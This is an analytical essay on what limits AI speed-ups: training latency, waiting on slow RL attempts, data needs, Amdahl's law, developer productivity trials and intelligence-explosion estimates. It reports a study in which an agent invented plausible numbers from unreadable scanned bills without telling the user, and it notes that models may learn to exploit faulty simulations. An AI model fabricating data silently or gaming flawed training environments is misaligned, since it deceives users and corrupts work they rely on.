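Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the calculation. A model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer needs 480 multiplications in series for one update. If starting each multiplication and exchanging its results takes 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion updates fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, that is 7.3 quadrillion tokens. A common rule for using computation efficiently is to train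 on 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model that could be trained in three months has nearly 400 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 operations.

Efficiency would fall well before that. Above about 2 × 10^28 operations, a three-month run on H100s needs so many chips that each one has too little work to keep it busy. The largest known run in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. If training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they were then, they would reach 2 × 10^28 operations around 2028.

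These limits are very sensitive to the assumptions. The size of the largest model is proportional to the batch size and inversely proportional to the latency. Because a larger model needs more data, total computation grows with the square of the model's size. Doubling the batch size or halving the latency therefore quadruples the computation in the largest possible training run.

The original estimate assumed that the batch size grows only with the cube root of the model's size. When Epoch AI used the faster growth that Zhang and her co-authors measured, the point where efficiency falls moved from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 operations. Models with fewer, wider layers would raise the limits too, but there is little research on how much quality they would lose.

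Money may limit training runs before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run with 10^30 operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. They also say that these latencies are much too small to matter for training runs in 2024, when a single matrix multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds. The latency limit is real, but it is a poor explanation for why training takes months today.

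Competition limits the length of a run as well. A developer who starts early has more time to train, but one who starts later has better chips and methods. Suppose the two kinds of progress together make training g times as efficient each year, and the finishing date is fixed. The total amount of effective training is then largest for a run that lasts

L = 1 / ln g

years. Epoch AI estimates that better methods contribute a factor of 3 per year and better hardware 1.35, so g is 4.05 and L is 8.6 months. Training times for leading models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and would reach this length around 2027. Faster progress would make long runs even less attractive. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the best length would be about five months.

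### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Training on text teaches a model to continue what people have written. Developers use *reinforcement learning* to teach it to complete tasks. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and each update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the software compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the update makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

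In the simplest arrangement, no update can start until every attempt in the batch has ended. The attempts run in parallel, but each one is a serial stream of tokens and actions, so extra chips do little to speed up the last one to finish. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DORA* that in mathematics and programming, the longest 1% of outputs are more than ten times as long as the median. With 256 attempts in a batch, an update has a 92% chance of having to wait for at least one output that long.

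Programs that use tools have the same problem. *Heddle* (2026) reports that in a test with a programming agent, the longest completion time was more than four times the median. *BatchGen* (2026) describes training on 16 chips in which the last few attempts took 30% to 80% of the whole batch's time, while at least half of the chips were idle.

In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) split eight chips between making attempts and calculating updates. The four chips that calculated updates were idle for 49.5% of each round, and earlier work they cite found idle time of up to 81%.

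Faster chips remove only part of this delay. Suppose the slowest attempt takes four hours, three spent generating tokens and one running tests and waiting for other programs. Generating tokens ten times as fast would cut the total to 1.3 hours, and infinitely fast generation would still leave one hour. If every attempt included a day of unavoidable waiting, 1,000 updates would take nearly three years.

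### Updating without waiting

*Asynchronous* training starts an update as soon as enough attempts have ended and lets the others continue. The late attempts come from an older version of the model, so developers call them *stale*. Stale attempts can be poor training data because they may contain mistakes the current model no longer makes.

Systems can arrange this in several ways. In DORA, some chips keep running the old weights until their attempts end, while others start new attempts with the latest weights. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system that alternates the same chips between attempts and updates, so small teams don't need two groups of chips. *Part II* (2025) describes a more limited method, which switches the chips to other attempts whenever one attempt is waiting for its software environment.

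ThunderSync avoids stale attempts altogether. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which isn't available until the last attempt ends. But most of the calculation doesn't depend on the average:

gradient for the group = (Σ rᵢHᵢ − r̄ Σ Hᵢ) / (mσ)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, Hᵢ is the gradient for that attempt alone, r̄ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m is the number of attempts. The chips can calculate each Hᵢ when its attempt ends and add it to the two sums. When the last score arrives, only a subtraction and a division remain.

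| System | Tasks | Speedup over waiting for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (Hu and colleagues) | Public benchmarks | Up to 2.12 |
| *Agent Lightning v1.0* | Agent tasks | About 2 |
| ThunderSync (Kang and colleagues) | Programming and terminal tasks | Up to 1.9 |
| Switching between attempts (*Part II*) | Simulated household tasks | 1.58 |
| Switching between attempts (*Part II*) | Software tasks | 1.23 |

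The best overall speedups are all close to twofold. DORA made attempts up to 8.2 times as fast, but an update also includes scoring and training. Hu's team puts attempts at 50% to 80% of the work. If they make up 60%, then by Amdahl's law an 8.2-fold gain on them speeds up the whole update about 2.1 times.

ThunderSync has an even clearer limit, because each update still has to wait for the last attempt. At best, it can do all the calculation for updates while attempts are being made, which doubles the speed if the two take equally long. If the attempts take ten hours and the calculation takes one, the speedup is at most 1.1 times.

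Training on stale attempts seems to reduce a model's performance modestly. Kang and colleagues found that models trained with ThunderSync for 128 chip-hours solved 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points more of the test tasks than models trained asynchronously for the same number of chip-hours. They were testing their own system, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

Asynchronous training can also distort what the model learns. Short attempts finish first, so the earliest updates would contain too few long ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes countering this by generating several batches' worth of attempts before the first update. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that attempts can go stale in a queue as well as during generation. Faster generation alone therefore doesn't keep them fresh.

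Despite these difficulties, DeepSeek now uses the method for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its engineers first tried sending out several extra batches at once, but this made the training measurements swing sharply. They then tried starting a new task whenever a group of attempts ended, but long attempts still caused delays.

A limit on staleness brings back some of the waiting. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training that discards any attempt containing text generated with weights more than five updates old. The model can learn from a ten-hour attempt only if no more than about five updates happen in that time, or one every two hours. More frequent updates would discard the longest attempts, which Hu's team considers among the most valuable. Asynchronous training can make learning from long tasks several times as fast, but the length of the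 tasks still limits how often the model can usefully be updated.

### How much text and practice a model needs

Models make up for some of this slowness by processing large amounts of data, but they also need far more data than people do. At Brysbaert's 238 words per minute, someone who read eight hours a day for 50 years would get through 2.1 billion words, or 2.8 billion tokens. A model with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 trillion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per weight. That is 500 times as many as this reader would get through, and 10,000 times as many as someone who read for an hour a day for 20 years.

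If training takes three months, the model processes about 180,000 tokens per second, or 8 million words per minute, which is more than 30,000 times human reading speed. But it needs 500 times as much text as the 50-year reader, so it finishes only 200 times faster.

Even this comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight, conversation and physical experience, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model also learns about far more subjects than any one reader does. The difference in the amount of text is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure how much a person and a model would each learn from the same page.

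Models need a lot of practice too. Each GRPO update in the ThunderSync experiments used 256 attempts, so 100 updates take 25,600. A programmer making one attempt per working hour would need almost 13 years to make that many, and would surely improve long before the end. Training a model takes much less time because it makes the attempts in parallel. In one test, ThunderSync reached its target in about 15 hours on eight chips, while ordinary training took 29. Both started with a model that had already learned programming from text.

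The supply of text could limit training. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow 50% by 2030. Allowing for images, video, sound, repeated use and differences in quality, it expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by then. That would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations. At the low end, data would run out long before latency became the limit. Text written by models could add to the supply, although its value depends on whether someone can check it.

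### Pooling experience

Copies of a model can share what they learn more directly than people can. Their weights are identical, so the software can average the gradients from all their experiences and send the same update to every copy. Unlike a hospital, which has to train each new surgeon, a company can train one model and install it on thousands of machines.

Steinhardt predicts that by 2030, AI copies learning in parallel could provide 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day. He assumes a million copies, each learning at human speed. Together they would gain a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, slightly more than his figure.

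He reaches the million copies in two ways. He forecasts that the computation used to train such a model could instead run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training takes at most 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at once. His other estimate starts from a service with 250 million daily users, who each request about six minutes' worth of text. Together, their requests would produce a million days of activity per day.

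The number of copies is plausible, but the estimate counts hours of activity, not how much the model learns from them. Many conversations end with no sign of whether the answer was right. Many others are redundant, because the millionth example of a common mistake adds very little.

Steinhardt argues that sharing what copies learn works well because batches of millions are routine and learning suffers little below the critical batch size. Above that size, the benefit of adding attempts shrinks quickly. If the critical batch size for a skill is 10,000 attempts, a million copies making one attempt each would form a batch 100 times that size. They would need about half as many updates as 10,000 copies, so the extra 990,000 copies would only make learning about twice as fast.

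The pooled experience of many copies also differs from one learner's long experience. A million copies can each treat a different patient today, but none of them will know until next year whether the treatment prevented a relapse. Copies working at the same time can't learn from each other until the next update, whereas an apprentice's later work builds on what she learned earlier.

### Whether thought can replace observations

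A fast thinker might need less data if it could work out the answers from what is already available. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out both sides of the dispute over how far reasoning can replace new data.

Sceptics such as the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argue that uncertainty about the future grows so fast with time that more computation soon stops improving predictions. Weather is the standard example. Forecasters have far fewer measurements than the atmosphere has ways to vary, and small errors in the starting conditions grow. If the errors double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead at the same accuracy requires starting measurements about 1,000 times as precise, which faster computation can't provide.

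Sotala replies that such limits exist but that people may be far from them. His best evidence is a forecasting contest with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also more accurate than the other volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead.

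This is good evidence that better thinking can get more out of the same information. It's weaker evidence that thinking can replace information, because the superforecasters could follow the news and learn from the results of earlier questions. Some events may be impossible for anyone to predict. Sotala quotes an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that the history of the 20th century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, and no forecaster could have predicted their sex before they were conceived.

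Thought can reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, and mixing the compounds doesn't change their effects. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Instead, a researcher could number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare one mixture for each digit position, containing every compound with a 1 in that position. The ten results give the number of the compound that works, digit by digit, and all ten tests can run at the same time.

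But nine tests can't be guaranteed to find it, because nine yes/no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A thinker with a good theory of chemistry might rule out most compounds in advance, but that theory would depend on earlier measurements. If the existing evidence fits two theories equally well, thinking more can identify the experiment that would decide between them, but someone still has to run it.

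Games and proofs are different because the rules are completely known. A computer can generate new game positions and find out who wins without measuring anything in the physical world. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person in less than a day by playing only against itself. Mathematics has a similar advantage when a program can check each proof, although finding a proof may still take a very long search. In these domains, faster chips let a system generate training data faster as well as compute faster.

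The next table shows how many updates fit into 90 days if each must wait for the result of a new attempt and the calculation takes no time. The durations are illustrative.

| Time until the result | Example | Updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Checking a short proof | 7.8 million |
| 1 minute | Running a program's tests | 130,000 |
| 1 hour | Completing a long programming task | 2,160 |
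| 1 day | Growing bacteria overnight | 90 |
| 90 days | Growing a fast crop | 1 |

Faster chips can shorten the wait in the first three rows of the table, but they don't make bacteria or crops grow faster. A good simulation could give faster feedback on some biological questions. However, building one requires measurements of real cells or plants, and a model that practises in a faulty simulation may learn to exploit its errors. Laboratories can also run many experiments side by side, which gives each update more data but doesn't shorten the wait for results.

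## Whole tasks: tools, experiments and people

Outside training, too, AI systems often have to wait for things that generating tokens faster doesn't speed up. A programming agent waits while a program's tests run, and it may then wait another day for a colleague to approve the finished change.

### The part of a job that stays slow

Amdahl's law quantifies how much such waits slow the whole job. The table shows the overall speedup for jobs with different shares of thinking time.

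| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If a ten-hour job consists of six hours of thinking and four hours of waiting, a hundredfold speedup in thinking cuts the six hours to less than four minutes but leaves the waiting unchanged. A thousandfold speedup would save only about three more minutes. In a job that is 99% thinking, going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speedup makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast.

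Most jobs have more than two parts, and each may speed up by a different amount. The new time is the sum of each part's share of the original time divided by its own speedup. For example, a software job might be half writing code, a fifth running tests, a fifth review by colleagues and a tenth meetings. If writing goes 20 times as fast and testing twice as fast, the job takes 2.5% + 10% + 20% + 10% = 42.5% of the original time, so it is 2.4 times as fast. Making the writing instant would raise the overall speedup only to 2.5, while halving the review time instead would raise it to 3.1.

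Records of how people spend their time can understate how much of a task is waiting, because people think while they wait. If a chemist plans her next experiment while a reaction runs, and the planning takes longer than the reaction, she loses no time. An AI that finishes the plan in a second still has to wait for the reaction to finish.

### Changing the job

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays organised the same way, but a fast thinker can reorganise it. Suppose a research project consists of ten one-day experiments in a row, and the researcher spends a day and a half before each one deciding what to try. The project takes 25 days, of which 60% is thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast and the experiments still run in sequence, the project takes just over 10 days.

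An AI could instead do ten times as much thinking before each experiment as the researcher did. If that let it finish after five experiments, the project would take 5.75 days, which is 4.3 times as fast as the original. Running several experiments at once could save more time, though some would be unnecessary and later ones couldn't use the results of earlier ones.

The same approach works for software. An agent can run the few tests most likely to fail before it runs the full set, so it finds most mistakes sooner. It can also start another job while it waits, which raises throughput but doesn't make the first job finish any sooner.

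Waits for other people are often harder to remove. A company can stop requiring a colleague's approval for small changes, but then it has to accept more risk or catch mistakes another way.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared how long people and AI agents took on 16 office and computing tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three experienced freelancers for each task and gave the same tasks to four agents. On tasks that people and agents both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

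This is elapsed time, so it includes the agents' use of tools. But it doesn't show how much faster the agents thought, because they also worked differently. They wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, while people used a mixture of programs, spreadsheets and drawing tools. A person who writes a script to clean 10,000 rows of data also finishes long before someone who edits them by hand.

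The agents' work was also worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent that couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without telling the user. Comparing only successful attempts is a fair way to measure speed at equal quality, but users don't know in advance which attempts will succeed.

Suppose an agent does a task in 11.7% of the time a person would need, as in the study. A person then checks the work, which takes 10% of the time the whole task would take by hand, and redoes the task if the agent has failed.

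| Agent's chance of success | Average time, as a share of doing it by hand | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 42% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 22% | 4.6 |

Making the agent ten times as fast would raise the speedup in the first row only from 1.4 to 1.6. Raising the agent's chance of success from 50% to 95% would increase the speedup far more. These figures hold only if the check catches every failure, which is difficult when an agent invents plausible data.

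Wang and colleagues also looked at freelancers who chose to use AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the result. The second figure is weak evidence because it is based on only about three of the 48 recorded human attempts.

Dividing a task between a person and an agent according to ability worked better in a small test. One agent had failed at a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the work went 68.7% faster than when a person did it alone. The study's agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably fail less often.

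An older comparison gave AI agents and human experts the same amount of time and measured the quality of their work. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in AI research engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

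Newer models do better against people who are given more time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports on two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On problems such as making a program run faster, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Calculating a speedup from these scores would also require knowing how long the models took.

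### Trials with software developers

Most people still use AI as part of their own work, so the time they save also depends on how long they spend giving instructions and checking results. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then randomly chose which of the 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, the developers could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

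Random assignment makes this good evidence about these developers and the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, with a plausible range from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI slowed developers down.

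The real gain was probably larger. According to METR (2026), some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial missed some of the cases where AI was likely to help most.

The trial also had difficulty measuring the speedup for developers who run several agents at once. Suppose a developer supervises three agents, each of which takes two hours on a task that would also take her two hours. She finishes three tasks in the time she used to need for one, but each task still takes two hours. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, partly because so many developers work this way.

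People's estimates of the gain are much higher than the trial results. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. But when asked about the value of their work, they gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times. One possible reason is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

On one question about value, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. The upward trend is plausible, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

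### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of *pull requests* each merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

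The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could explain some of that increase. To estimate the part due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months.

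Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

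The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked about one more day per month, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was, and AI may simply write longer code.

Developers produced twice as many changes, but they didn't finish each one sooner. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from the first saved version to the final decision than others by the same developer in the same month. Most of the delay came after a person started reviewing them. The writing phase was only about 3% shorter, though this excludes any time AI saved before that first version.

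These results resemble the effect of adding workers to a team more than that of making each worker faster. If a developer completes twice as many changes and each stays open 22% longer, she has about 2.4 times as many open at once. Completing twice as many changes is still a large gain for a company with many separate improvements to make, but it is much less useful for a single urgent repair.

Review became the slow part of the job. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company changed the process in response.

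| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Overall waiting times rose during 2025 and then fell, but careful human review remained slower than before. Among changes that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced the average wait by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

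Reorganising the job in this way may have lowered the quality of the work, though the data show no sudden drop. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many repairs. But these measures can miss faults that appear months later and code that nobody at the company understands well.

Evidence on review from other projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found longer waits at their company but no increase in rounds. AI can also help developers respond to reviewers. At Google, developers used automatically generated edits to address 7.5% of review comments.

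The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's first trial, on mature projects, found a slowdown. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

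They compare the slow rise in output to the arrival of computers in offices between the 1970s and the 1990s. Those investments also paid off only after companies had changed their procedures and taught people new skills.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain from lines of code through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

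| Activity | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

MIT Sloan quotes a report that developers can now do in minutes what used to take a day. That claim is consistent with the small increase in releases, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release.

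Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with an *elasticity of substitution*, a number that shows how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. A standard formula relates it to output:

Y = (wXʳ + (1 − w)Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here X is the amount of code from the earlier stage, H is the human effort at the later stage, w is the weight of the code, σ is the elasticity and Y is output. X, H and Y all start at 1. The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, so r is −3. If w is one half and human effort doesn't change, doubling the code multiplies output by only 1.21, and unlimited code multiplies it by 1.26.

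Amdahl's law is the same formula with σ = 0.5. With equal weights, unlimited code would then double output. The lower estimate therefore implies a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law does. This could be because developers don't put all the time they save on writing code into reviewing and releasing it, or because much of the extra code isn't useful.

The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them. Counting only code would not reveal either problem.

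The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and they count each release as one even if it contains more improvements than before. The results are strong evidence that counts of code exaggerate the gain in finished products, but they don't show that the value of software rose by only 30%.

### Returns to speed in research

The boldest claims about speed concern AI research, because faster research could lead to AI that does research faster still. In the 1990s Yudkowsky offered a simple version of the argument. If computer speed doubles for every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers run on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite.

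A fixed wait changes this result. If 6 of the original 24 months are spent making the new computers, and that time stays the same, the first four doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months. No doubling can take less than 6 months, so progress becomes at most four times as fast. To exceed that limit, the AI would have to speed up the manufacturing too.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that training a leading model takes about three months and that smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less. It also estimates that putting better chip designs into production takes many months and that building new chip factories takes years. Software improvements can therefore feed back into research sooner than hardware improvements.

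Forethought puts the theoretical limit at about 100 times the recent pace of progress. At that pace, *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software, would double every day or so instead of every three months. Developers couldn't sustain this with three-month training runs, so they would need much shorter runs or ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

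Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much faster software research would go if AI did all of it. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so together they do 900 times as much thinking. They expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8.

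An eightfold gain from 900 times as much thinking implies that each doubling of thinking makes progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden give two main reasons for these diminishing returns. The researchers still need chips for experiments, and the number of chips is fixed in Davidson and Houlden's model. Researchers working in parallel also get in each other's way, for instance by trying the same idea.

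The second problem should affect extra copies more than extra speed, because a single fast researcher doesn't have to divide the work. But the basic equation in Davidson and Houlden treats the two cases alike, because it uses one quantity for all the thinking. Historical evidence on research mostly comes from hiring more people, so it may understate what faster thinking could achieve. This gives less reason to expect large gains from speed where experiments limit progress.

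After the initial speedup, better AI would do more research and might accelerate progress further. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They define a year of progress as what software and hardware improvements together have recently produced in a year.

Their scenario has no pauses for people to understand the results, check for safety or assess legal risks, so it leaves out some of the waits that slowed the software company. It also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would speed up progress. They describe the model as a rough calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

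In one illustration of a millionfold increase in effective compute, the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, from 30,000 to 30 million, while their thinking speed grows only fourfold, from 30 to 120 times that of people. The researchers would also be more capable, which might matter more than their number or speed.

### Whether experiments set the pace

AI researchers often test an idea by training a model with it, so even an AI system that thinks very fast may have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other development, and 10% for final training runs. The amount of computing power used for experiments shows that researchers find them useful, but not how much progress would slow with fewer of them.

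The disagreement depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments. The next table uses the elasticity formula to show how much this matters. It gives the increase in research output from 900 times as much thinking with the same number of chips, assuming both inputs have equal weight and researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Elasticity between thinking and experiments | Increase in research output |
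|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2 | 240 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. The gains from more thinking have a limit only if the elasticity is below 1, though they may still diminish at 1 or above.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the models. A clever researcher can learn a lot from few chips if small models are a good guide to large ones, but otherwise has to wait for large experiments.

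A company could get better evidence by randomly varying how much labour and computing power each research team gets. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Managers' guesses could be wrong in the same way as developers' guesses about their own speed, but would still be more informative than what companies publish now.

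### Testing for a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their condition has three parts:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

Efficiency here means how little computation a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. The *return to research* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the researchers set the return to 1.

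The other two parts use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI models. Existing data suggest that tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points, which gives the last part a value of 6.5. The middle part must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

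The researchers estimate from engineers' reports that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. The product is then about 0.6. A 1% gain in efficiency would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%, so AI would speed up progress but would not make it keep accelerating.

The estimate of 9% is uncertain because it relies on people's reports of their own productivity. If they exaggerate as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true value is lower. The threshold may also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and each point of capability has to contribute more.

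But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the condition could still hold in the near future. Two members of the team say in a note published by METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then slow down. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process infinitely efficient, the total would only halve. This is Amdahl's law applied to the amount of computation rather than to time. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that some methods have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

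Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is a poor measure of research speed, because in the study of GitHub developers a larger increase in lines of code went with only 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that fully autonomous development of a successor is "not there yet".
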